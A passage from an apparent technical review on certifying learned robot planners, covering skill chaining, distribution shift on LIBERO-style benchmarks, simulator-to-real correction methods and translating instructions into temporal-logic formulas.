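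A general rule such as "Don't heat anything that could damage the microwave" covers metal bowls, foil and sealed jars, but a simple program can't decide what could cause damage. The filter therefore needs a learned model, which makes it hard to certify for the same reasons as the planner. In Europe it might also count as a machine-learned safety function and need an outside assessor. A narrow rule about metal bowls is much easier to check, but it wouldn't stop the robot from heating foil.

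Filters can also block safe tasks. Yin and colleagues used GPT-4 to inspect each step of a plan and halt the robot if the step seemed unsafe. The filter stopped some hazardous tasks, but it also rejected many safe ones and made almost no difference on the tasks with standing conditions. One likely reason is that a filter checking only proposed steps won't detect a missing one, such as turning off a burner, unless it also keeps a timer, as the soup filter does.

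False blocks accumulate over a long task just as failed steps do. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of safe steps, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 18% of safe ten-step tasks. As with runtime monitors, false alarms can also outnumber real ones. If one step in 1,000 is hazardous and the filter catches 90% of those, it will make about 22 false blocks for each correct one. Many owners would soon try to turn it off.

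The case for restricting a robot to a fixed list of permitted steps is strongest in factories. Engineers at a car plant can list every object the robot will handle and permit only the few steps its job requires, with little loss of production. In a home, a list short enough to check would rule out much of what people buy the robot to do.

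## Whether evidence about single skills carries over to new combinations

Limits on speed and force hold in whatever order a robot uses its skills, but a claim that the robot will succeed may not. People who favor contracts and people who favor whole-task testing disagree about how far evidence on single skills can support a claim of success.

Contracts let tests of single skills cover millions of sequences, but only if each skill succeeds as often at any point in a sequence as it did in its own tests. Advocates of whole-task testing doubt that it will, because turning a switch after putting away the bread may be a different problem for a neural network from turning the same switch at the start of a test. If they are right, tests of single skills are still useful for finding faults, but certifying success requires testing a sample of whole tasks.

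Both sides accept the chain rule, but they differ over whether anyone can learn its conditional success rates without running the sequences.

### Order, timing and execution

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, RoboCombine, to test whether success on single skills carries over to new combinations. Motus, the best of their four models, succeeds about 89% of the time on single skills, so it would complete two steps about 79% of the time if the steps were independent. On new two-step tasks, such as placing a cup on a coaster and then bread in a basket, it completed both steps in only 19.7% of attempts, even though it was given the correct order and the moment to switch.

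A robot can fail such a task because it puts the steps in the wrong order, switches at the wrong moment or can't carry out a step. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues ran the same model on the same tasks with different amounts of help:

| What the model receives | Who decides when to switch | Both steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| The full instruction | The model | 10.0% |
| One skill at a time, in the correct order | A predictor that watches the camera image | 17.4% |
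| One skill at a time, in the correct order | The simulator | 19.7% |

Perfect timing added only 2.3 percentage points, and a gap at least that large would appear about 44% of the time even if timing made no difference. Errors of order are harder to isolate, because the second row also replaces the first row's one long instruction with two short ones. Zhang and colleagues define another run, in which a language model works out the order, but report no result for it. Execution is the clearest problem, since Motus still failed four times in five when order and timing were both correct.

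Training on some whole sequences doesn't solve this, since success fell from 40.0% on those sequences to an average of 7.7% on new ones. The drop is also a problem for people who test whole tasks, because success on one set of tasks was poor evidence of success on another.

### The state one skill leaves behind

Zhang and colleagues blame the handoff state for much of the trouble, because each skill started from a standard arrangement in training.

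Motus turns a switch 84% of the time when that is the whole task. In four longer tasks, it had to place an object first. It completed both steps in seven of 20 attempts when it had to place bread in a basket, and in none of 60 when the object was a container, a fan or a phone. Yet it places the container more reliably than the bread when either is the whole task. These counts include failures on the first step, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern among attempts in which the first step succeeded. A contract for turning the switch could still be true if its entry states excluded those that result from placing the container, but then the two skills couldn't be chained.

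If unfamiliar starts are the cause, training from a wider range of starts should help. Zhang and colleagues took arm and object positions from the last part of successful single-skill demonstrations, and trained π0.5 to begin other skills from those positions wherever that was physically possible. No training example contained two skills in a row. They compared this with randomly disturbed starts, and with returning the arm to its standard pose between the steps. All four versions received the correct order and timing:

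| Version of π0.5 | First step completed | Second step, given the first | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35% | 8% | 2.63% |
| Randomly disturbed starts | 34% | 13% | 4.21% |
| Arm returned to its standard pose between steps | 32% | 30% | 9.47% |
| Starts taken from the ends of demonstrations | 46% | 40% | 18.16% |

Returning the arm to its standard pose without moving the objects raised success on the second step from 8% to 30%, which is good evidence for the handoff explanation.

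The first-step figures, calculated from the other two columns, show that handoffs can't be the whole explanation. With ordinary training, the model completed the first step, before any handoff, in 35% of attempts, compared with its published average of 83% on single skills. The most likely reason is that the table also held the objects for the second task, which would make the scene unfamiliar from the start. The first step also accounts for about half of the new training's advantage over returning the arm. A certifier who measures a skill therefore has to vary the clutter around it as well as the state it starts from.

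Tests on a real two-armed robot were more encouraging. The robot had learned 16 skills and made five attempts at each of 13 sequences of two to five steps. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for partial progress, so a robot that finished the first of two steps and moved on to the second scored 0.7. The robot averaged 0.67 when it was given the steps in the correct order and a camera-based predictor chose when to switch, compared with 0.16 when it was given the full instruction.

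The scores on the two-step tasks imply 17 complete successes in 25 attempts, or 68%. Multiplying the robot's success rates on the separate skills predicts 64%. The evidence about single skills appears to have carried over here, though with only 25 attempts the 95% interval for the success rate is wide (about 46% to 85%). These handoffs were also easy, because the first skill barely changes the conditions for the second, as in moving a persimmon and then pressing a button.

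### Familiar tasks in place of new ones

A robot can also fail at a new combination within a single step. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained a simulated arm to grasp whichever of five objects the instruction named. During training, each object appeared in three of five small regions of the table. For the test, they placed each object in the two regions where it had not appeared, so every object and region was familiar and only the pairing was new.

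SmolVLA, a small VLA model, succeeded in 44% of 100 attempts at familiar pairings and 0% at new ones. The arm finished within 5 centimetres of the right object in every attempt at familiar pairings, but in only 2% of attempts at new ones. It still grasped something in 31% of attempts at new pairings, down from 57% at familiar ones. So the model kept much of its ability to grasp but went to the wrong place, probably because it had learned where each object usually lay. In a harder version of the test, with the objects placed anywhere on the table, success was 2% even after 100,000 demonstrations.

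In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang and colleagues found the same kind of failure in larger models. They asked four publicly released models that had learned, for example, to put a wine bottle on a rack and a bowl on a stove to put the bottle on the stove. The models' average success rates ranged from 88.8% to 97.4% on six familiar pairings and from 2.0% to 50.9% on five new ones.

They then checked what the robots had done instead. The best model on the new pairings, π0.5, completed the requested task in 50.9% of attempts. In 41%, it completed a different task from its training, usually by moving the right object to a familiar destination, such as the bottle to the rack. In the other 8%, it completed no task. Completing the wrong task is harder to catch than dropping a bottle, because every movement looks competent. A runtime monitor that detects unfamiliar views and hesitant motion could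 easily miss it.

In another simulation, training on one skill at a time did not make models reliable on new combinations. Yang and colleagues trained three models on separate skills, then ran the skills in order. The demonstrations covered only matching colours, such as a red cube on a red plate. The models succeeded at least 99% of the time on these familiar combinations. On mismatched colours, they succeeded 13% to 26% of the time with two skills, and 0.3% to 6% when they also had to press a button. Testing the skills only in familiar combinations would not have revealed these failures.

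### Training for recombination

These failures may reflect how developers train current models more than any fixed limit. Yang and colleagues propose CRAFT, a method that keeps a camera image from a demonstration but changes the instruction to a new combination. No recording shows the right movement for that pairing, so CRAFT finds another demonstration of the skill the new instruction calls for and trains the model's internal representation of the instruction to produce the right movement in that demonstration. On a real arm, success with mismatched colours rose from nine of 60 attempts to 43 of 60, and success with matching colours stayed at 19 of 20. In simulation, the three models reached success rates of 64% to 84% with two skills and 32% to 63% with three. CRAFT requires every skill to appear in the demonstrations. It also requires the operations to come in a fixed order, so it doesn't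 yet address instructions that rearrange the steps.

*APT* first trains the part of the model that produces movements on images and movements alone, then adds instructions. This order is meant to prevent the vision shortcut. On LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that swaps the positions of familiar objects or names a different target, the model succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 11% for π0.5. On a real arm, it picked and placed objects it had not met in fine-tuning in 61 of 80 attempts, compared with 36 of 80 for π0.5. The APT model could also handle the test with two tasks in one prompt, where π0.5 tended to continue the first task and put everything in the storage box. All the objects in that test were familiar, and the developers acknowledge that their model has no explicit memory for tracking progress through a long task.

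*Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, by another team, reports a less favorable result for the APT model. In its test of several models on 16 recombined tasks, with 50 attempts at each, APT succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 39.0% for π0.5. APT did better than π0.5 when the instruction named a different target object (33.5% against 25.0%) but far worse when a familiar task moved to another scene (1.5% against 41.0%). A gain on one kind of recombination is therefore weak evidence of a gain on another.

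### Bringing the arm back to a familiar start

Developers can build a system around the model, instead of retraining it, to restore conditions like those in its training. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* introduces one called ReGuide, which uses the model's next few movements to predict where the arm is heading. If the arm is heading toward the wrong object, ReGuide moves it to a position near the right one, similar to those in the training demonstrations, and returns control to the model.

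ReGuide raised the success rate of an unchanged π0.5 from 39.0% to 94.5% on the 16 recombined tasks. That result used exact object positions from the simulator. With positions estimated from images, the success rate was 87.5%. On a real arm, success rose from 15% to 90% over 100 attempts at new pairings and unseen objects.

A further check suggests that the model's own skill still works in new combinations. When a fixed routine that lowers and closes the gripper replaced the model's movements after the first handover, success fell from 94.5% to 38.1%. But ReGuide recombines objects, destinations and scenes within one short task, so these results don't cover longer sequences of skills.

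*LiLo-VLA* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to long sequences. A conventional motion planner moves the gripper to a set position relative to the next object. A VLA model then carries out the skill using only the wrist camera, with the other objects blacked out. The system checks the result and retries the skill if it failed. If the robot may have dropped an object, it goes back to the step where it picked that object up.

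In simulation, LiLo-VLA succeeded in 69% of attempts at 21 tasks, with ten attempts at each. The team reordered the steps of six tasks to compare it with π0.5. After training on the original order, π0.5 succeeded 83% of the time in that order and 0% in the new one, often because it kept following the original order. LiLo-VLA succeeded 78% of the time in the original order and 85% in the new one. On sequences of nine to 16 skills, LiLo-VLA succeeded 44% of the time and π0.5 never did.

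This is the best evidence here that skills can carry over to long new sequences, but the system needed a lot of support. Someone supplied the sequence of skills, and the simulator supplied the exact position and outline of every object. Without the motion planner, success on the 21 tasks fell from 69% to 0%, and without retries it fell to 8%. On a real arm, LiLo-VLA succeeded in 85% of 40 attempts, five at each of eight task set-ups, but a person checked whether each skill had worked. On a reordered sequence of eight skills, it succeeded in three of five attempts.

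Both systems are engineered to make sure that each skill starts in a state where it works, which is what a contract requires. A certifier could build on this, but would also need evidence for the parts that locate the objects, move the arm and check the result.

### How errors grow with length

Even skills that carry over perfectly will fail occasionally, and longer tasks create more chances for failure. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, examine a related question about in-context learning, in which a language model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. They consider a long task that never appeared in the model's training but has already been split into subtasks that did. They prove that the accumulated errors of the separate steps set an upper limit on the error in the final result. One poorly learned subtask can therefore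 account for most of that error.

A bound of this kind can't cover tasks of unlimited length if every step has the same error. When errors add up across steps, as skill failures do in the worst case, a limit of 1% per step guarantees nothing for tasks of 100 steps or more.

Small physical errors can be less harmful over a long sequence than outright failures, because a skill may correct part of the error left by earlier skills. Suppose each skill halves any existing error in a cup's position and adds up to 1 centimetre of its own. The error then never exceeds 2 centimetres, however long the sequence. If each skill corrects none of the existing error, the total could reach 50 centimetres after fifty steps. LiLo-VLA's motion planner limits this build-up by measuring the object's position again before every skill. But later skills cannot repair some damage, such as a broken bowl.

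### The price of testing pairs

Testing every pair of skills is a possible compromise, because each test then includes a real handoff. A robot with 50 skills has 2,450 ordered pairs, and 299 flawless runs are enough to claim 99% success on one pair, so testing them all would take 732,550 runs. At a minute per run, not counting resets, that would occupy one robot for 509 days or twenty robots for about 25. Testing the 50 skills one at a time would take 14,950 runs.

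Even a robot that fails once in 10,000 runs would fail about 73 times in 730,000 runs, so testers would have to allow for some failures and run even more tests.

If every pair passed, and each skill's success depended only on the skill before it, a five-step sequence would succeed at least 96% of the time (0.99⁴, one factor for each handoff). But earlier skills can matter too. Suppose a robot has to open the dishwasher, pick up a plate and carry it to the table. It may pass the tests for opening then picking up and for picking up then carrying, but fail the full sequence because the open door blocks its way. Testing every sequence of three different skills to the same standard would take about 35 million runs, or 67 years at a minute each.

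Engineers could reduce the number of tests by grouping similar handoff states. If the 50 skills leave the robot in only six kinds of situation, such as with an empty gripper above the counter, there are 300 combinations of a situation and a next skill. Testing them would take 89,700 runs, or about two months for one robot. This approach depends on showing that the states within each group are interchangeable for the next skill. That is easier to show if the arm returns to a standard position between skills, but the state of the objects can still differ.

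### An experiment that would settle it

Since the two sides make different predictions, an experiment could decide between them for a particular robot. Testers would measure the success rate of each skill from tidy starts, then from states left by other skills, and then measure the success rate of pairs of skills. They would use each set of measurements to predict the average success rate on 300 new sequences of three to ten steps, drawn at random from the instructions people are likely to give. They would publish the predictions before running any of the sequences.

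They would then run each sequence twice, once with the correct order and timing supplied and once with the planner deciding both. The first run tests whether the skills combine, and the difference between the two shows how much the planner's decisions lower the success rate. If the prediction from handoff states came within a few percentage points of the measured rate, certifiers could rely on contracts for that robot. If only the prediction from pairs came that close, they would have to test pairs of skills. If all the predictions were much too high, those who favor testing whole tasks would be right. A sample of 300 is large enough to clearly distinguish a true rate of 70% from a prediction of 80%.

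Testers could also use a simulator to directly test the assumption that only the previous skill matters. They could save the state after the robot picks up a plate, once with the dishwasher open from an earlier step and once with it shut, and run the next skill many times from each saved state. If the success rates differed by more than chance would explain, the description of the handoff state would have to include whether the dishwasher is open.

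RoboCombine already has much of what the experiment needs, including single-skill success rates and runs with the correct order and timing, but its simulated tasks have at most two steps. On present evidence, a VLA model working alone would probably fail the experiment. A system like LiLo-VLA might pass if it can accurately locate every object in the room.

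## Whether test tasks and simulators represent real use

That experiment would have to draw its 300 sequences from the instructions people are likely to give, and nobody knows exactly what those are. Success-rate bounds and conformal prediction have the same problem, because both assume that future tasks come from the same source as the test tasks, with the same probabilities. If an owner gives the robot a different mix of tasks, neither guarantee applies as stated.

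Owners will give a general-purpose robot tasks it wasn't tested on, because manufacturers sell it on the promise that it will do what people ask. Someone who has watched it fold towels will eventually hand it a fitted sheet. Owners also stop requesting the jobs it does badly and try harder ones once they trust it, so instructions collected before the robot went on sale gradually stop resembling its work. The overall success rate is little help to an owner with a new job. A description of past failures would help more, and so would an estimate of the robot's success rate on that job, but the estimate would need its own evidence.

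A simple bound shows how much new tasks can matter. If a share ε of the tasks in use are of kinds that nobody tested, and the rest keep the same mix as in the tests, then

success rate in use ≥ (1 − ε) × success rate in tests

A robot with a true success rate of 90% on the tested mix of tasks is guaranteed an overall success rate of at least 81% if a tenth of its work is new, and at least 63% if three tenths is new. It may do better, but the tests provide no evidence that it will.

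### What an average allows

A marginal guarantee holds only on average over the mix of tasks, even if that mix never changes. If missions with hot liquid make up 10% of use, a robot can fail every one of them and still meet a 90% guarantee by succeeding at everything else. Similarly, a planner that uses conformal prediction meets a 90% target exactly if its set of options contains the right one in 97% of ordinary missions and 27% of hot-liquid missions.

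The guarantee averages over homes too. Suppose the robot always fails with hot liquid and always succeeds otherwise. A household where half the missions involve hot liquid, such as soup or tea, gets a 50% success rate from a robot with a valid 90% certificate.

To prevent this, testers can sort missions into groups and calibrate or test each group separately, but the work grows with the number of groups. An error allowance of 5% requires at least 19 calibration missions per group. If ten groups each had the 400 missions that Ren and colleagues used, labelling would take about 40 hours instead of four. For success rates, 29 flawless runs are enough to claim 90% success for one group with 95% confidence. To be 95% confident that the claim is true for all ten groups, testers need 51 flawless runs in each, or 510 altogether. For 99% success, they need 5,280 altogether.

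Testers should draw the runs for each group directly, because random sampling would take about 5,100 missions to collect 51 from a group that makes up 1% of use.

The number of groups also multiplies when testers combine features. Ten kinds of task, five kinds of kitchen and four kinds of lighting make 200 groups, which need 3,800 calibration missions at 19 per group. If testers kept adding features, every task would eventually have its own group. A new task would then have no past cases to justify discarding any option, so the robot would have to ask every time. It makes more sense to choose a few groups in advance, starting with those in which a failure would do the most harm. The robot must then identify which group a new mission belongs to before it acts.

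### Altering a standard test

Researchers have measured how far success can fall when the test changes, mostly with LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO tests a model on the same instructions, objects and backgrounds it was trained on, with the objects moved too slightly for a viewer to notice. They altered the objects' appearance or positions, the instructions' wording, the task or the background, and gave each model 50 attempts per task.

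Models that had scored above 90% often fell to zero or nearly zero when objects moved or the task changed. With the objects moved, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, while OpenVLA and π0 never did. Rewording the instructions lowered scores less, but partly because the models weren't using the words. Given only "xxx" as an instruction, one model still fetched the salad dressing it had learned to fetch. With the bottle removed, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood.

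Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built a larger test with 10,030 altered tasks. They also generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in altered scenes and used them to train OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, further:

| What changes | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT after training on altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.6% | Not reported |
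| Camera position | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| All altered tasks | 53.6% | 67.9% | 79.5% |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but some are not. The camera, for example, could move to twice its original distance. Further training helped most with the camera, but the starting pose remained a serious weakness.

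Newer models do much better on the altered tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model, which learns to predict how a scene will change as well as how to move, and 85.7% for π0.5. With a new starting pose, the newer model succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 6% for π0. The 2025 scores therefore don't represent the current state of the field.

A good score on one set of changes is weak evidence of a good score on another. π0.5 scores about 86% on LIBERO-Plus, but in the *APT* tests it scored only 11% on LIBERO-PRO. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* tested 17 kinds of disturbance and found that making models more robust to visual changes did not make them more robust to other kinds.

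A certifier also can't predict the effect of combined changes by testing each one alone and multiplying the results. Suppose a robot keeps 80% of its successes when the lighting changes and 70% when the camera moves. If the two effects were independent, it would keep 56% when both happen. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each change and each pair of changes, and the pairs consistently reduced success more than this calculation predicts.

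None of these scores estimates success in homes, because the researchers decided how often each change occurs. The figures for π0 imply an average success rate of 90% if the camera is out of position in 5% of homes and nothing else changes, but 54% if it is out of position in half of them. The robot is equally fragile in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the task distribution.

### Moving a camera on a real robot

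Real robots can be just as sensitive to details that a tester might not think to record. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four models on a robot arm that moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one plastic tote to another. Between runs, the team moved the external camera and the destination tote to the left or right of the workspace. When the camera and destination tote were on opposite sides, the source tote blocked part of the camera's view of the destination.

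| Model | Completion rate, camera and tote on the same side | Completion rate, opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 57.8% | 35.6% |
| π0.5 | 51.1% | 45.0% |
| ACT | 35.6% | 31.6% |
| SmolVLA | 12.1% | 9.5% |

GR00T's rate fell by 22 points when the camera and tote were on opposite sides instead of the same side, while the other models' rates fell by three to six. GR00T was the best model in the same-side arrangement and π0.5 was the best in the other, so a buyer could choose the wrong model because of where a tester happened to put the tote. Arkhangelskiy gives no confidence interval for GR00T's drop, but with 69 runs in one arrangement and 59 in the other, the drop is probably not just chance.

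PhAIL recorded the arrangement in every run, which made it possible to find the effect and to adjust the result for a customer's own mix of arrangements. If the customer's camera and tote are on opposite sides 80% of the time, GR00T's expected completion rate is 40% (0.2 × 57.8% + 0.8 × 35.6%).

### Adjusting the guarantee

That calculation is a simple case of reweighting, one of three ways to correct a guarantee when use differs from testing. Each requires different information about how the two differ.

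If engineers know only a limit on how much the mix of missions will change between testing and use, they can calibrate more strictly. The size of the change is the largest difference between the probability of any set of missions in testing and its probability in use. If two-bowl missions rise from 10% to 20% and everything else shrinks in proportion, the change is 10 points. The chance that the robot keeps the right option can fall by at most the size of the change, so to guarantee 80% after a change of up to 10 points, engineers calibrate for 90%. With the nine calibration missions from the soup example, the threshold becomes the ninth smallest error score, 0.85, instead of the eighth, 0.62. A robot that gives the plastic bowl 80% and the metal one 15% would have acted alone under the old threshold, but under the new one it keeps both options and asks.

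This protects against any new mission, but the error rate can far exceed a strict target. With an error allowance of 2%, a 10-point change could raise the error rate to 12%. If engineers can instead show that no mission becomes more than twice as likely as in testing, the error rate at most doubles, to 4%. That condition rules out missions that never occurred in testing, since any increase from zero is more than a doubling. In both versions, engineers have to base the limit on knowledge of how people use the robot, because the old calibration missions contain no information about it.

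Reweighting requires more knowledge but can require less added caution. Suppose three of the nine calibration missions involved two bowls, and these had the three highest error scores. In a new home, two thirds of missions involve two bowls, twice the share in testing. Each two-bowl case should now count double and each of the others half. When the robot faces another two-bowl mission, the total weight is 11, including 2 for that mission. The threshold is the lowest score such that the cases at or below it make up at least 80% of this weight, or 8.8. The cases up to 0.62 add up to only 7 and those up to 0.85 add up to 9, so the threshold is again 0.85.

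Engineers can find the weights by counting how often each kind of mission appears in a log of instructions, without labelling any right answers. But weighting reduces the effective amount of data, here from nine cases to about six equally weighted ones. It is also valid only if each kind of mission is as hard in use as it was in testing. If the new home has clear glass bowls that the camera misreads, counting the old two-bowl cases twice won't correct for that. Engineers also can't weight a kind of mission that testers never included.

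The third repair is to recalibrate while the robot works. After each mission, the program adjusts the threshold:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (m − ε)

Here m is 1 if the robot's set lacked the right option and 0 if it included it, ε is the error allowance, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With ε at 20% and η at 0.05, a threshold of 0.62 rises to 0.66 after a mistake or falls to 0.61 after a correct set. One mistake raises the threshold as much as four correct sets lower it, so over time it settles where mistakes occur in about 20% of missions.

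This guarantee holds even if the tasks change constantly in unknown ways. After T missions, the share of missions with mistakes differs from ε by at most (1 + η) / (ηT). At η = 0.05, that is 21 percentage points after 100 missions, which is too loose to be useful. The bound falls to 2.1 points after 1,000 missions, which would take over three months at ten missions a day.

After each mission, the program needs feedback on whether the set contained the right option. When the robot asks for help, the person's answer provides it. When the robot acts alone, somebody has to notice if it used the wrong bowl. The method also adjusts only after a mistake, so it is better suited to errors that waste a few minutes than to dangerous ones, such as starting a fire.

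### Correcting a simulator with real runs

A simulator can test a robot in thousands of kitchens overnight, including kinds that testers rarely encounter, but simulated results alone support claims only about the simulated robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* describes SureSim, a method that uses a small number of real runs to correct the results of a large number of simulated ones.

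Testers draw environments at random from the task distribution, copy all of them into a simulator and run the robot there. They then run the real robot in a randomly chosen few. The estimated success rate is

average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired runs

Suppose the robot succeeds in 85% of 2,000 simulated kitchens. In the 100 kitchens that testers also set up for real, it succeeds in 88% of simulated runs and 70% of real ones, a difference of 18 points. Subtracting 18 points from 85% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 67%. This is lower than the 70% measured in real kitchens because the robot's higher simulated success rate in those 100 kitchens suggests they were slightly easier than usual.

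SureSim turns this estimate into a confidence interval that is valid however inaccurate the simulator is, though a bad simulator makes the interval wider. Simulation narrows the interval only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. For a robot that succeeds 70% of the time, this means the simulator must match the real outcome in more than 79% of kitchens if its errors are equally often too optimistic and too pessimistic, or in more than 70% if they are all too optimistic.

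SureSim reduced the number of real runs needed by 20% to 25% in experiments with a network trained for a single task and a version of π0 trained further on several tasks. A test that would otherwise need 300 real runs would need about 225 to 240, which helps but doesn't change what testers can feasibly certify. The paper also gives an example in which the simulator is too inaccurate to save any real runs. As a precaution, one version of the method reserves a quarter of the permitted error for an ordinary interval based only on the real runs.

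SureSim's guarantee requires all the environments, simulated and real, to be random draws from the task distribution. It can therefore correct for errors in a simulator's physics, but not for a choice of environments, such as kitchens, that doesn't represent that distribution.

### Right ranking, wrong success rates

Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, shows why the correction matters. He built a detailed simulation of a cheap robot arm, the SO-101, and ran five systems on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on the real arm. None of the systems had trained on real data from his set-up. The tasks included putting objects in a bin and placing one object between two others.

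| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The simulator ranked all five systems in the same order as the tests on the real arm, although the last two differed by only one success on the real arm, so their order is uncertain. It overstated every system's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. A certifier who treated the best system's 45 simulated runs as real would claim a success rate of at least 73% at 95% confidence, above the 64% the system achieved on the real arm.

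Subtracting a standard correction wouldn't work either, because the right amount ranged from 9 points for MolmoAct2 to 31 for GR00T. It also varied by task. GR00T put a single object in the bin in nine of nine simulated runs but only three of nine real ones. Hickok attributes much of the trouble with bins to the real bin being far lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place.

Hickok suggests reading simulated success rates as upper limits on real ones. That held for these five systems but isn't guaranteed to hold for others. Other simulators may not even rank systems in the same order as real tests do. He cites a study with 1,115 real runs in which SIMPLER, a well-known simulator, ranked five models poorly.

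His paired results also show that SureSim's value depends on how often simulation and reality agree. They agreed on the outcome in 56% to 91% of layouts, depending on the system. By SureSim's formula, with plenty of simulated runs, the system with 91% agreement would need over a third fewer real runs for the same precision. For the system with 56% agreement, adding the simulated runs would widen the interval.

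### Betting on real results

Pairing is burdensome because testers have to reproduce each real kitchen in the simulator. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids pairing by using simulators only to decide how to bet in a sequential test.

Their program applies the running-score test for a single planner to every possible success rate μ at once, multiplying each score by 1 + λ(r − μ) after each real run. The rates whose scores have never reached 20 form the 95% interval. The simulators supply a predicted average result, m, and a variance, v, which set the size of the bet:

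λ = κ(m − μ) / (v + (m − μ)²)

The constant κ, at most 1, controls how large the bets are. If the simulators predict 80% success, v is 0.16. At κ = 1, the bet against a true rate of 50% is λ = 1.2, so a success multiplies the score by 1.6 and a failure multiplies it by 0.4. Seven successes in a row would rule out a true rate of 50%. The program can use many simulators at once, and after each real run it gives more weight to those that predicted the results well.

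The interval remains valid even if every simulator is wrong, because only real results change the scores and the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 20 for any betting strategy. However, the program would place bad bets and take longer to rule anything out.

Chen and Weng report intervals 51.6% narrower than those from earlier methods, and 32% narrower with 30 real runs or fewer. Since the width of an interval usually shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an earlier method would need about twice as many runs to match the 32% reduction. The comparison covers several earlier methods, so the gain over the best of them may be smaller. The real runs must still be independent draws from the conditions in which people will use the robot.

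### Extending a certificate to new tasks

Suppose a certificate covers 40 kinds of kitchen task, and an owner wants the robot to load the dishwasher, which isn't one of them. The most direct evidence would be tests on a fresh sample of dishwashers, dishes and kitchens. If the robot succeeds in 29 out of 29 randomly drawn cases, testers can claim 90% success for this task, regardless of the other 40.

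A manufacturer would prefer to argue that success on the 40 kinds makes success on others likely. Testers can check this by sampling kinds of task. They could list the kinds of request owners make that the certificate doesn't cover, draw 29 at random and run each 29 times. If all 841 runs succeeded, they could claim with 95% confidence that the robot succeeds at least 90% of the time on roughly nine in ten kinds on the list. Few robots would pass today, and a test that allowed some failures would need more runs. Even if a robot passed, loading the dishwasher could be one of the exceptions, so a task that could cause serious harm needs its own test.

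Simulation can reduce the number of real runs, but testers have to check the simulator on the new task. Hickok's simulator was much less accurate for some tasks than for others, and a correction learned from dry bowls on a counter may likewise be wrong for wet plates in a rack. Testers need new paired simulated and real runs with wet plates, or new real runs for a betting-based test.

After the sale, the manufacturer can log requests and track the share that falls outside the certificate. If that share reaches 20%, a 90% certificate supports a success rate of only 72% across all requests. The robot could instead ask its owner to confirm every request of an uncertified kind, which would keep the certificate's scope clear but mean more questions for the owner. The robot would have to recognize such requests, which can be hard when the wording is ambiguous. An owner who says "sort out the plates"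 might want them loaded into the dishwasher, stacked in a cupboard or laid on the table, and the robot may not have a certificate for all three.

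## Whether the formal task matches what the person meant and what the robot sees

Before a planner can prove its plan correct, it has to interpret an instruction such as "sort out the plates" and express it as a formula. The proof covers only that formula, which may not match what the owner meant. The proof also relies on facts such as "the fridge is shut", which the robot has to infer from camera images.

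Critics say that proofs only shift errors to the interpretation step, which the proofs don't cover. A model checker will approve a plan that satisfies the formula even if the formula describes the wrong task. Defenders reply that every planner has to interpret the sentence and the images, and most do it inside a neural network. Writing the interpretation as a formula at least lets someone check it before the robot moves.

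### Two readings of "don't leave the fridge open"

In the soup instruction, this clause could mean only that the fridge must be shut by the time the soup is served. In linear temporal logic (LTL), this lenient reading is

F (hot ∧ F (served ∧ ¬open))

The clause could also mean that the door mustn't stand open while the soup heats. If "heating" means that the microwave is running, the strict reading is

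F (hot ∧ F (served ∧ ¬open)) ∧ G (heating → ¬open)

Suppose the robot opens the fridge, takes out the soup, heats it in the plastic bowl, shuts the fridge and carries the bowl to the table. This plan satisfies the lenient formula but violates the strict one. If the translator chose the lenient formula and the owner meant the strict one, the checker would approve the plan and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

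Always choosing the stricter formula doesn't solve the problem, because the strict formula would also stop the robot from fetching milk while the soup heats, which the owner might want.

### Building a formula one symbol at a time

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, present a translator that limits how often the formula is wrong. It writes the formula from left to right. Each symbol is either an operator, such as F or ∧, or a fact, such as "the robot has picked up the red box". For each symbol, the program does the following:

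1. It gives GPT-4o the instruction, the rules and the formula so far, and asks ten times for the next symbol.
2. It discards answers that break the rules and merges answers that mean nearly the same, such as "red box" and "red package".
3. It treats each symbol's share of the remaining answers as the model's confidence, and keeps every symbol whose share reaches a threshold.
4. If one symbol is left, it adds that symbol to the formula. If several are left, it asks a second model, DeepSeek V3, and keeps only the symbols that pass the threshold for both models.
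5. If several symbols still remain, it asks the user to choose. If the right one isn't among them, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

Suppose "red box" has 75% of the answers after merging and "green bottle" has 25%. The program adds the red box without asking if the threshold is 30%, but consults DeepSeek if it is 20%.

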